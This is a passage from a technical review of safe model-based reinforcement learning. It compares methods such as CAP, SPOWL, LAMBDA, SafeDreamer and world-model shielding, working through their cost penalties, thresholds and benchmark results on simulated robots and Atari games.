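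The trade-off is different for a physical machine. A robot making ten decisions per second would take 12.5 hours to collect 450,000 steps and 56 hours to collect 2 million. Six hours of computing is worthwhile to avoid 43 hours of wear and possible collisions. But 12.5 hours of driving with an unfinished policy is still a lot, and nobody has shown that the method would behave the same way on hardware.

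### Cautious agents collect poorer data

Jayant and Bhatnagar also found that a constrained agent needs more data to learn its model. They trained models on PointGoal with and without the cost constraint and plotted the error on held-out data against the number of transitions collected. The error settled sooner without the constraint. They attribute this to the constrained agent exploring less, so that the same number of transitions covers fewer kinds of situation.

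The experiment is small, with one task and eight random initialisations of the networks. It is also a little hard to interpret, because if each model's held-out data came from its own agent, as in the main algorithm, the two curves measure errors on different sets of states, and the narrower set might be easier to predict. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits the odd result from Kurutach and colleagues, in which the rule that tracked real performance most closely produced the worse model.

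When the performance ratio falls, the algorithm collects new episodes with its current policy. If that policy keeps well clear of hazards, the new data will look much like the old, and the retrained model will be no better in the places the robot avoids. The algorithm then has no reliable way to discover that a faster route past a hazard is safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that every safe exploration method faces some version of this problem, since all of them confine the agent to a subset of states and actions, and a larger subset makes the agent more likely to collect the high-reward data it needs to improve.

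According to Jayant and Bhatnagar, the effect was stronger on DoggoGoal, where a four-legged robot with 12 controls has to reach the goal, and MBPPO-Lagrangian failed there.

| Method | Final reward on DoggoGoal |
|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 21.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6 |
| safe-LOOP | −0.1 |
| MBPPO-Lagrangian | −0.7 |

They see this as evidence of how hard it is to learn a model of a complicated robot. That difficulty can explain only a small part of the lost reward, though. PPO-Lagrangian uses no model, and the constraint alone reduced its reward by more than 90% compared with unconstrained PPO. Whatever stopped PPO-Lagrangian from learning to walk safely would have hampered MBPPO-Lagrangian even with perfect predictions.

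The 80-step rollouts may have made things worse. They are manageable for the Point and Car robots, which do not fall over, but a simulated legged robot may have fallen long before step 80.

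## Correcting predicted costs with the costs of real episodes: CAP and adaptive thresholds

MBPPO-Lagrangian allows for model error by multiplying the cost limit by a fixed factor, regardless of how much the model has improved or how familiar a state is. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Shen, Bastani and Jayaraman, 2021) describes CAP, which raises the predicted cost of each simulated step in proportion to the model's uncertainty about that step and adjusts the scale of this increase after every real episode.

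### A surcharge on uncertain steps

If $c(s,a)$ is the predicted cost of an action and $u(s,a)$ is the model's uncertainty about its result, CAP plans as if the cost were

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \kappa\, u(s,a),$$

where the multiple $\kappa$ is never negative. The expected sum of $\tilde c$ in the model has to stay under the limit $d$. With $\kappa = 1$, a step with no predicted cost and an uncertainty of 0.2 counts as 0.2, so a plan can use up its whole allowance in unfamiliar states without a single predicted violation.

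The justification is a bound on how far the real cost $J_C(\pi)$ of a policy can exceed its cost in the model, $\hat J_C(\pi)$:

$$J_C(\pi) \le \hat J_C(\pi) + \gamma B\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t D(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of next states, and $B$ is a constant that covers the range of possible future costs. If $\kappa$ is at least $\gamma B$, and $u$ is at least $D$ wherever a policy goes in the model, then a policy that meets the limit in the model under the raised cost also meets it in reality. The expectation is over simulated states, so the agent can compute everything in the condition except $D$.

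For environments with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues prove that the agent can replace $D$ with a quantity it does know. If it has tried action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n$ times, it can use

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8n}\,\ln\frac{4K|S||A|}{\delta}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With probability $1-\delta$, every policy over $K$ rounds of training is then safe.

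The guarantee needs a great deal of data. In the paper's test, an 8-by-8 grid with four actions and 30 rounds, $u$ is about $10.3/\sqrt{n}$ for $\delta = 0.05$. The distance $D$ cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has tried an action 107 times in a given state. The experiment collected 15,000 samples, an average of about 59 per state-action pair. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of this size may leave no permitted policy. They use $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ instead, with a much smaller $\kappa$, so the proof no longer applies.

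### Three episodes by hand

After each real episode, CAP compares the episode's cost $J_C$ with the limit:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \kappa + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. This has the same form as the update of the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. The difference is that $\lambda$ makes all predicted cost more expensive, while $\kappa$ affects only steps about which the model is unsure.

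One of the paper's tests limits the speed of the simulated HalfCheetah robot. The cost of each step is the robot's speed, and the limit on the discounted sum of costs is 152, which corresponds to a steady speed of 1.52. The starting value of $\kappa$ is 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If $u$ is 0.1 at every step, the planner permits a predicted speed of at most $1.52 - 0.1\kappa$. The costs below are invented.

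| Episode | $\kappa$ during the episode | Highest predicted speed allowed | Real cost | Change in $\kappa$ | $\kappa$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.42 | 157 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.37 | 149 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.40 | 144 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

In the first episode, the robot plans to run at 1.42 but runs at 1.57, so the model's error of 0.15 exceeds the margin of 0.1. The violation raises $\kappa$, and the robot runs slower in the next episode. By the third episode, retraining has cut the model's error to 0.04 and the margin is larger than necessary, so $\kappa$ falls and the robot may plan a speed of 1.48 in the fourth.

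The example applies the formula directly, but the experiments passed the update through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each change by the typical size of recent ones, so $\kappa$ would usually have moved by about 0.1 per episode or less. The real cost comes from a single episode, so a lucky run can lower $\kappa$ even when the policy is no safer.

### From a grid to a racing car

On the grids, the agent slipped in a random direction 20% of the time, and rewards and costs were random. Over 100 grids, CAP had no violations in 30 rounds, while the same method with $\kappa = 0$ had about 10. Fixed values of $\kappa$ between 0.01 and 0.1 gave between 0.7 and 6 violations and earned 5% to 8% less than CAP. CAP's count of zero is a little doubtful, because Ma and colleagues report in the appendix that its average return in the first round was higher than the best policy within the limit can earn,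 and they suggest that the first policy may break the constraint. If so, the count presumably leaves that round out.

For larger problems, CAP uses a planner instead of a policy network. Before each action, the planner samples 500 sequences of 30 actions and simulates them in the model. If at least 50 sequences meet the cost limit, it keeps the 50 with the highest reward; otherwise it keeps the 50 with the lowest cost. It then samples new sequences around these and repeats the process five times. The real share is zero because the planner chooses every action by simulation. The rollout length is 30 steps, and CAP refreshes the model after every real episode.

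The pseudocode compares the cost of a 30-step plan with the limit for the whole episode, which would permit a speed of almost 6. But the results show that the limit restrained the robot, so the code probably rescales one of the two numbers.

The model is an ensemble of five probabilistic networks, and $u$ is the largest spread that any of them predicts. That spread mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty, so on a windy track the penalty would stay high until $\kappa$ came down. In the second task, which uses camera images, $u$ is the disagreement between networks, a better measure of missing data. Rollouts in that task are 12 steps long.

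The "real" environments were HalfCheetah in MuJoCo and Car-Racing, a driving game seen from above. In Car-Racing, the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which a wheel skids, and the cost limit is zero. CAP trained for 100 episodes on HalfCheetah and 200 on Car-Racing.

| $\kappa$ | HalfCheetah return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over limit | Car-Racing return | Cost (limit 0) | Episodes over limit |
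|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |

CAP's return of 1,456 on HalfCheetah is close to the most the limit allows, since a robot running steadily at 1.52 would earn about 1,520. PPO-Lagrangian needed ten times as many steps to reach 1,437 and went over the limit in 108 of its 1,000 episodes (11%). FOCOPS, another model-free method, did so in 203 (20%). CAP went over in only 1.7% of its episodes, whereas CMBPO and MBPPO-Lagrangian reduced violations mainly by finishing training sooner. HalfCheetah is an easy test, though, because the cost is simply the robot's speed, which the model predicts at every step and can learn from any episode.

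Car-Racing is harder, and CAP skidded in almost half of its episodes. PPO-Lagrangian had a similar total of 101 but ended with a car that did not move.

The ablation does not show that adapting $\kappa$ makes training safer than a well-chosen constant. A fixed value of 1 produced fewer violations on both tasks, but it reduced the return by 25% on HalfCheetah and by most of its value on Car-Racing. The adaptive rule's benefit is that nobody has to find the right constant, and the table shows that the useful range is narrow. On HalfCheetah, raising $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 1 cut the number of episodes over the limit from 70 to zero.

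On Car-Racing, the rule can raise $\kappa$ but never lower it, because costs are never negative and the limit $d$ is zero, so $J_C - d$ is never negative. The uncertainty penalty still shrinks as the model becomes more certain, but the rule cannot undo an early increase in $\kappa$ that was too large.

### A threshold taken from the policy

CAP reduces what it learns from an episode's cost to one number, which it applies in every state. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, June 2025) introduces SPOWL, which instead adjusts its caution at every step. SPOWL combines a planner with a learned policy, and its safety threshold depends on the policy's expected costs from the current state.

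The usual constrained planner, which CAP also uses, discards any plan whose predicted cost exceeds a fixed threshold. Latyshev and colleagues tested two versions of this planner with a planning horizon of three steps. The first adds a cost value function, which estimates all the cost that will follow the plan. Early in training, the policy is unsafe, so these estimates are high, almost no plan qualifies, and the agent hardly explores. Performance improved only once the estimates fell below the threshold. Raising the threshold from 1 towards 25 let more plans qualify but sharply increased violations.

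The second version counts only the cost of the three planned steps. It learns faster but detects hazards too late. With a threshold of 1, an agent could incur nearly one unit of cost every three steps, or about 70 in a 200-step episode, without any plan being rejected. Thresholds small enough to prevent this reduced the reward considerably.

SPOWL simulates several action sequences from its own policy and averages their predicted rewards and costs, including the value functions' estimates. The planner uses these averages as thresholds, keeping a candidate sequence only if its predicted reward is at least the average reward and its predicted cost is at most the average cost. If no candidate qualifies, the planner uses the policy's sequences.

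Suppose the policy's sequences have predicted costs of 4, 5 and 6. SPOWL's threshold is then 5, so a plan with more reward and a cost of 4.8 is acceptable. A planner with a fixed threshold of 3 would have rejected that plan and learned nothing. Later, when the policy's cost has fallen to 0.5, SPOWL rejects the same plan.

As a second check, the agent takes the plan's first action only if the value functions predict at least as much reward as for the policy's action and no more cost. Otherwise it follows the policy. In the experiments, over 60% of actions came from planning. Using only the policy worked better on a complicated four-legged robot, whose model takes longer to learn, while planning helped on tasks that involved pushing an object around hazards.

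The paper calls this mechanism "progressive risk-taking", which is misleading because the threshold is loosest at the start, when the policy is most dangerous. If the policy's expected cost is 40, the planner accepts a plan with a cost of 39. The actual limit is used only in training the policy, where an augmented Lagrangian (a Lagrange multiplier plus a penalty on the squared violation) pushes the expected cost towards 0.1. Unlike CAP, the planner also doesn't compare predicted costs with a real total. If the cost value function misses a hazard, it misses it for both the plan and the policy, and both checks pass.

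### When a more accurate model is a worse one

Latyshev and colleagues also chose an unusual kind of model to address a problem called objective mismatch. A model is trained to be accurate, but a more accurate model doesn't always lead the agent to better decisions.

Suppose two models predict the position of a robot near a wall. Model A is off by 2 centimetres at every position, so its mean squared error is 4. Model B is off by 1 centimetre at 99% of positions and by 15 centimetres at the 1% next to the wall, so its mean squared error is $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 225 = 3.24$. Training would select B, although the robot is more likely to hit the wall with B.

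Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and showed how severe it can be. They started with a model of a cart balancing a pole, which a planner used to earn a reward of 176. They then searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood of held-out data. The altered model fitted the data slightly better, but the reward fell to 98. Because they searched for this model deliberately, the experiment shows that the gap exists but not how often ordinary training produces it. However, in a comparison of 1,000 ordinarily trained cart models, accuracy over the whole range of states showed no clear relation to reward.

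These experiments measured reward, but safety probably suffers more, since a cautious agent has little data from the states next to a hazard. CAP partly avoids this problem because a real episode's cost reflects whatever the model got wrong, including errors that barely affect the usual training loss. But $\kappa$ can only multiply the uncertainty $u$. If the networks are confidently wrong about the wall and $u$ is 0.001 there, correcting an error of 0.15 requires a $\kappa$ of 150, which would make every other unfamiliar state forbidden.

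One alternative is to train the model and the policy together. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) derives a single objective for both, so that improving either one raises a lower bound on the expected return. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, and the policy learns to avoid states where the simulation is easy to spot. However, the survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the resulting model tends to predict transitions towards high-value states. This optimism speeds up learning but is a drawback for safety, and CAP does the opposite by adding pessimism to its predictions.

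SPOWL belongs to another family in the survey, value-equivalent models, which need to predict only the quantities that matter for decisions, not the next observation. If a cable swinging from the robot affects neither reward nor safety, the model can leave it out. SPOWL's model builds on TD-MPC2, a planning method without safety constraints. It compresses the state into an internal representation and learns to predict the next representation, the reward, the cost and the two value functions with a single training loss. The cost terms are essential because a model trained only to predict reward could leave out a hazard that doesn't affect reward.

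When Latyshev and colleagues made the model also reconstruct the original observation, the reward fell markedly and safety did not improve. This supports their choice but does not show that mismatch was the reason, because the extra task may have taken up some of the network's capacity.

Wei and colleagues cite evidence that training with value-equivalent models can go wrong when the value function is inaccurate, as it is early on, or when the model applies it to states unlike any in the data. For a cost value function, both conditions hold near hazards the agent has never reached. These models also fit the current policy's data, which *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a 2025 thesis, describes as tolerable when the task stays the same but a serious problem once the environment changes.

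### Safe at the end, less so on the way

The tests used Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor of Safety Gym, with five million real steps per task. Every method received the robot's sensor readings instead of images. The table lists the final return and then the cost per episode for five of the seven tasks. PPO-Lagrangian had a cost limit of 25.

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian |
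|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 14.5 / 19.7 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 2.0 / 33.7 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 3.7 / 33.6 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 |

SPOWL earned almost as much reward as TD-MPC2 on PointGoal1. On the other four tasks it earned about 30% to 70% less than TD-MPC2, but still far more than SafeDreamer and PPO-Lagrangian. CVPO, a model-free safe method, matched SPOWL's return on PointButton1, but at ten times the cost per episode. SPOWL also learned DoggoGoal1, the four-legged task on which MBPPO-Lagrangian had failed. The comparison with SafeDreamer is of limited use because SafeDreamer could not start collecting data on AntGoal1. It needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and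 the Ant's can end sooner.

SPOWL's final costs are much lower than its costs during training. On PointGoal1, its average cost per step over training was 0.0133, or about 66,500 in total over five million steps. TD-MPC2, which ignores safety, accumulated about 257,500. SafeDreamer had a lower cost rate than SPOWL during training on five of the seven tasks, partly because it often barely moved. Latyshev and colleagues say their most important limitation is that violations may occur early in training.

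SPOWL is also hard to place on the scale of real and simulated data. The rewards and costs that train its value functions all come from real transitions, and the model only predicts later internal representations, so its data are in a sense 100% real. Its rollouts are three steps long, and it retrains the model together with the value functions instead of in separate refreshes.

### Correction after the fact

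Both methods learn about danger from costs that the agent has already paid. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the cost measures.

HalfCheetah's speed is a graded cost, so CAP can measure that an episode at 144 is slightly under the limit, and an episode at 157 is a small breach that does no damage. With collisions, safe episodes carry much less information, since the cost is zero whether the robot missed the wall by a centimetre or a metre. With a limit of 0.1, or one collision in ten episodes, and $\alpha = 0.1$, every clean episode lowers $\kappa$ by 0.01 and every collision raises it by 0.09. Nine clean episodes cancel one collision, so $\kappa$ keeps falling until the robot collides about as often as the limit allows.

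Starting with a high $\kappa$ reduces the problem, and this seems to explain much of CAP's good record on HalfCheetah, where $\kappa$ started at a value that had produced no violations when fixed. The first real episodes were therefore slow, and the rule could lower $\kappa$ from there. This approach requires knowing a safe starting value.

The rule also reacts late. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows that the standard update of $\lambda$ is a form of integral control, which responds to the accumulated gap between cost and limit and therefore overshoots and oscillates. CAP's update has the same form, although Ma and colleagues describe it as a proportional-integral controller. If real costs are 100, 120 and 140 against a limit of 152, it lowers $\kappa$ three times in a row even though costs are rising toward the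 limit. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which reacts at once to the current gap, and a derivative term, which reacts to rising costs. In Safety Gym, this damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. With one noisy episode per update, however, a derivative term would often react to chance variation rather than a trend.

Researchers are still working on the delay. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes multipliers that alternate between penalizing too little and too much, and proposes a quadratic penalty to steady them. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a disturbance-estimating controller to reduce the oscillation further, so far only in simulation. Both methods concern $\lambda$ rather than $\kappa$, and neither can respond to a hazard before it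 appears in the costs.

The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) intervenes before the agent reaches the cost limit. During each episode, the agent adds the cost so far to a deliberately high estimate of the cost still to come, and switches to a policy already known to be safe if the sum would exceed the limit. The method requires this safe policy before training begins.

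## Policies trained only on imagined sequences: LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and shielding

MBPPO-Lagrangian trains its policy on a little real data at the start of each round and none afterwards. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer never train their policies directly on real transitions, but they use real experience to train the model and to supply the states where rollouts begin. Both can work from camera images, which are hard to predict because even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers.

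### World models

A world model is a learned model that compresses each image into a small internal state and predicts the next internal state instead of the next image. LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and the shielding methods below all use a design from the Dreamer family of algorithms, which includes DreamerV3. The internal state has two parts. One is a memory, $h$, which the network updates at every step from the previous internal state and action. The other, $z$, holds information missing from the memory, such as an obstacle that has just come into view. An encoder network computes $z$ from $h$ and the image when there is one, and otherwise another network predicts $z$ from $h$ alone.

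The model trains on recorded sequences of images, actions, rewards and costs. The training loss pulls the guess towards the encoder's output and favours internal states from which other networks can reconstruct the image and predict the reward and cost. After training, the model can run without images. The policy chooses an action, the model updates $h$ and uses the guess for $z$, and the other networks predict a reward and a cost. Repeating this 15 times gives one imagined sequence, which is a rollout in the internal state.

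In each training step, the algorithm updates the model on a batch of real sequences, imagines new sequences starting from the states in that batch, and updates the policy and value functions only on the imagined sequences. The policy depends entirely on what the internal state contains. If the compression drops a thin grey post, no imagined sequence will include a cost for hitting it.

### LAMBDA

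*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduces LAMBDA, an agent that allows for errors in its world model. An ensemble of large models would take a lot of memory and computing, so LAMBDA keeps one network and a probability distribution over its weights, a Gaussian fitted to the values they take during training. Each sample from this distribution gives a slightly different but plausible model.

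From each starting state, LAMBDA runs the same policy for 15 steps in five sampled models. Value functions estimate the reward and cost after the last step. The policy then trains on the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates.

Suppose five models predict rewards of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 14 and costs of 12, 14, 15, 19 and 28, and the cost limit is 25. Averaging them gives a reward of 10.4 and a cost of 17.6, well under the limit. LAMBDA uses the highest of each, 14 and 28, and because 28 exceeds the limit, its penalty on cost rises. The high reward estimate encourages the agent to try unfamiliar behaviour, while the high cost estimate discourages behaviour that any of the models predicts is dangerous. Safe MBPO dropped its worst-case predictions because they hindered exploration, but it used a single value for both reward and safety. In LAMBDA's tests,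 averaging the five models gave policies that were generally less safe and earned less reward, and it failed to solve one of the six tasks.

However, if one plausible model in ten predicts a collision, there is a 59% chance that none of the five sampled models does. LAMBDA draws new models at every update, so the collision would still affect about 41% of updates, but the policy would not be firmly constrained to avoid it.

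Because violations are rare in the data, LAMBDA also learns the cost as a yes-or-no classification and gives the unsafe examples more weight.

The agent makes 100 updates per episode of 1,000 steps, or one for every ten real steps. Each update replays 32 sequences of 50 steps and imagines 15 steps from every state in each of the five models, for a total of 120,000 imagined steps. That is 12,000 imagined steps per real step, slightly more than MBPO's maximum of 10,000. Training for a million real steps took about 18 hours on one graphics processor, while the simplest robot would need only about half an hour to perform that many steps.

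Safety Gym served as the real environment, observed through a camera on the robot, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Training lasted one or two million steps, depending on the task.

| Task | Final reward | Final cost per episode | Average cost per 1,000 steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
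| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA was the only method to meet the limit on all six tasks. On DoggoGoal1, which uses a four-legged robot, the three model-free baselines ended with negative rewards. But the last column of the table is above 25 for every task except PointPush1, where the robot achieved almost nothing. During training, LAMBDA incurred 47% as much cost per step as an unconstrained PPO agent, compared with about 40% for the two Lagrangian baselines. As with CMBPO and MBPPO-Lagrangian, any reduction in violations comes from needing fewer steps. Safety during learning is an open problem, according to As and colleagues.

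LAMBDA failed on PointPush1, where a robot has to push a box to a goal, because the box blocks the camera's view of the goal. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely.

Another objection is that LAMBDA is too cautious. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) point out that its pessimism leaves part of the cost allowance unused, which may reduce its reward, and that it has to generate many samples. Their method, Safe SLAC, uses a world model only to turn images into internal states and trains its policy on real sequences, so its real share is 100%. They report results competitive with more complex methods.

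### SafeDreamer

SafeDreamer, by Huang and colleagues, adds costs to DreamerV3 and comes in three variants. Two of them plan before every action. Their planner is much like CAP's and runs six rounds of 500 sequences of 15 actions, which takes about 45,000 model steps per action.

Because the planner scales each plan's cost up to a whole episode, the limit of 2 in the image-based tests is very strict. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a 15-step plan must have a predicted cost below 0.03, so even a 3% chance of one step in a hazard rules it out. Huang and colleagues avoided a limit of zero because it could make the planner reject every plan, since the cost predictor returns a small positive number even in safe states.

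The simplest variant, OSRP, ranks the surviving plans by reward. OSRP-Lag also subtracts the predicted cost times a Lagrange multiplier. This cost includes a value function's estimate for the steps after the 15th, so OSRP-Lag can account for hazards beyond the plan. The multiplier cannot exceed 0.1, so a unit of cost offsets at most 0.1 units of reward, and the cost limit used to filter plans probably affects safety more than this penalty does.

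The third variant, BSRP-Lag, trains a policy on imagined sequences without planning, using a cost penalty that depends on the imagined costs. To bring real costs close to zero, it sums the cost estimates over the 15 steps instead of taking the more natural average. This makes the constraint up to 15 times stricter, similar to how MBPPO-Lagrangian tightens its limit by multiplying it by 0.02.

Huang and colleagues list a "train ratio" of 512 for SafeDreamer without defining it. In Dreamer code, the term normally means the number of replayed steps the model trains on for each action the agent takes. With batches of 64 sequences of 16 steps, that gives one update for every two actions. Each action lasts four simulator steps, so SafeDreamer updates about once every eight real steps, close to LAMBDA's once in ten. Its imagined sequences are as long as LAMBDA's, but it doesn't measure model uncertainty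 and uses every sequence in full.

On five image-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, with five runs each, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and incurred 94.3% less cost. Huang and colleagues lowered LAMBDA's cost limit from 25 to 2 for this comparison, but LAMBDA's original settings were chosen for the limit of 25. They also tested SafeDreamer on three driving tasks.

| Environment | Method | Reward | Cost per episode |
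|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763 | 0.04 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775 | 580 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.4 |
| MetaDrive | SafeDreamer | arrives in 100% of tests | 2.2 |
| MetaDrive | PPO with a penalty in the reward | arrives in 72% of tests | 14.1 |

In Car-Racing, where the cost counts steps with a skidding wheel, SafeDreamer avoided nearly all the skids while losing less than 2% of the reward. The MetaDrive driving test is weaker evidence, since training and testing used the same road.

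In Safety-Gymnasium, the robot starts each episode clear of obstacles, so it can achieve zero cost by standing still. Low cost therefore means little unless the reward is also high. With image inputs, SafeDreamer achieved both, matching DreamerV3's reward on two of the five tasks. But it often barely moved in later tests of SPOWL, the method that takes its cost threshold from its policy, where SafeDreamer received sensor readings.

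Of the three variants, the planners did better on PointButton1, where obstacles move and predicting them at the moment of acting helps. BSRP-Lag did better on PointPush1, where it learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push faster. The planners seldom found this trick by sampling sequences.

Huang and colleagues also found that the size of the internal state and the image reconstruction loss both strongly affected how well SafeDreamer reduced cost. In SPOWL's tests, reconstruction lowered the reward without improving safety. The inputs may explain the difference, because a model can lose less information from a short list of sensor readings than from an image.

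### Checking each real action against simulated futures

LAMBDA runs its policy in the real environment without checking individual actions. Shielding, a technique from formal verification, adds this check. A shield is a kind of safety filter that switches to a backup policy when it rejects an action, instead of looking for the nearest safe action. Classical shields need a description of the safety-relevant dynamics in advance. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces this description with a DreamerV3 world model.

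The user supplies only a rule that labels states as safe or unsafe, such as "no collisions, and stop at red lights". Two policies train on imagined sequences of 15 steps. The task policy maximises reward, and the backup policy minimises cost. Before each real action, the agent does the following:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model simulates 512 futures that begin with this action and continue with the task policy for 15 steps.
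3. Value functions estimate the cost after the 15th step, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps.
4. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.

The 99% is the minimum 90% chance of staying safe over the next 30 steps, plus a margin of $\epsilon = 0.09$ for error in the estimate. If fewer than 507 of the 512 futures are safe, the agent switches to the backup policy.

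The number of simulated futures $m$ that the estimate needs is

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of an error larger than $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.09$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives $246.9 \times 5.30$, or 1,309 futures. With a perfect model 328 would be enough, but the bound reserves half of $\epsilon$ for the model's own error, and halving the allowance for sampling error quadruples the number of samples.

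Goodall and Belardinelli state that 512 futures are enough under a similar bound that covers only overestimates of safety. The proof requires a natural logarithm, which gives 1,138. (A base-10 logarithm gives 494, which may explain the claim.) The shortfall matters little, because the bound is very conservative when nearly all futures are safe. If the true chance of staying safe is 90% and the model overstates it by the full allowance, at 94.5%, the chance that at least 507 of 512 futures come out safe is still less than one in a million.

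Model accuracy is a much bigger problem. The bound assumes that in every state the total variation distance between the model's predictions and reality is at most $\epsilon$ divided by the look-ahead, which is 0.003 here. Goodall and Belardinelli also work out how much data this would take when the agent can count transitions in a table. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, their formula requires about 14 million tries of each action in each state. For video games, nobody can check the condition. They show that minimizing DreamerV3's training loss reduces an upper bound on this distance, but the distance itself remains unknown.

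The test for a safe future can also miss likely violations. Each violation has a cost of 10, and a future counts as safe if its discounted cost is below about 9.2. A violation predicted within the 15 simulated steps pushes the total above this threshold, so the test catches it. Beyond those steps, the value functions estimate an average cost. If every simulated future ended in a state from which the task policy crashes 80% of the time, they would estimate a cost of about 8, and all 512 futures would count as safe.

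The tests used five Atari games, with 10 million interactions and a single run per game. The table gives total violations during training.

| Game | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with Lagrangian penalty | DreamerV3 with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
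| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations by 21% to 97% compared with plain DreamerV3. It also raised the best score in three games, including Seaquest, where it rose from 4,860 to 145,550. Avoiding violations can raise scores because a violation in these games, such as a hit from an enemy, often also ends the run. On Enduro, a racing game, the model-free algorithm Rainbow crashed less often than the shielded agent. The shield also offers little protection early in training, because the agent learns the world model, the value functions and the backup policy from scratch.

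The original shield gave erratic returns in Safety Gym, where the fastest route often passes through a hazard. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, suspect that this happens because the task policy steers toward the hazard while the backup policy brakes, so the robot never learns to go around it. They added a safety penalty to the task policy's training and report more stable learning and far fewer violations than other safe RL methods.

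### Asking whether the backup policy can still cope

The 2023 shield looks ahead a fixed number of steps. The car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop. With 30 steps of a tenth of a second each, the look-ahead covers 60 metres, so the shield brakes 20 metres earlier than necessary. At 35 metres per second, the car needs about 122 metres but the look-ahead covers only 105, so the shield brakes too late.

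In a later method, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent instead estimates the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state if it takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy permanently. With a good backup policy, the car may keep going until it has just enough room to brake. A violation counts the same whenever it happens, which avoids the problem that discounting caused for Safe MBPO with slow failures, such as a drone's battery draining. The safety rules can also depend on the past, for example "never enter the room before the alarm is off".

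The user sets a limit on the probability of a violation over the whole episode, and the agent divides it among the steps. If the limit is 5% and the episode has 1,000 steps, each step gets 0.005%. Simulation alone could hardly verify so small a risk. If none of 512 simulated futures contains a violation, the risk is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, and confirming 0.005% would take about 60,000 futures. The agent would also have to rely on a learned value function, which would need to be extremely accurate.

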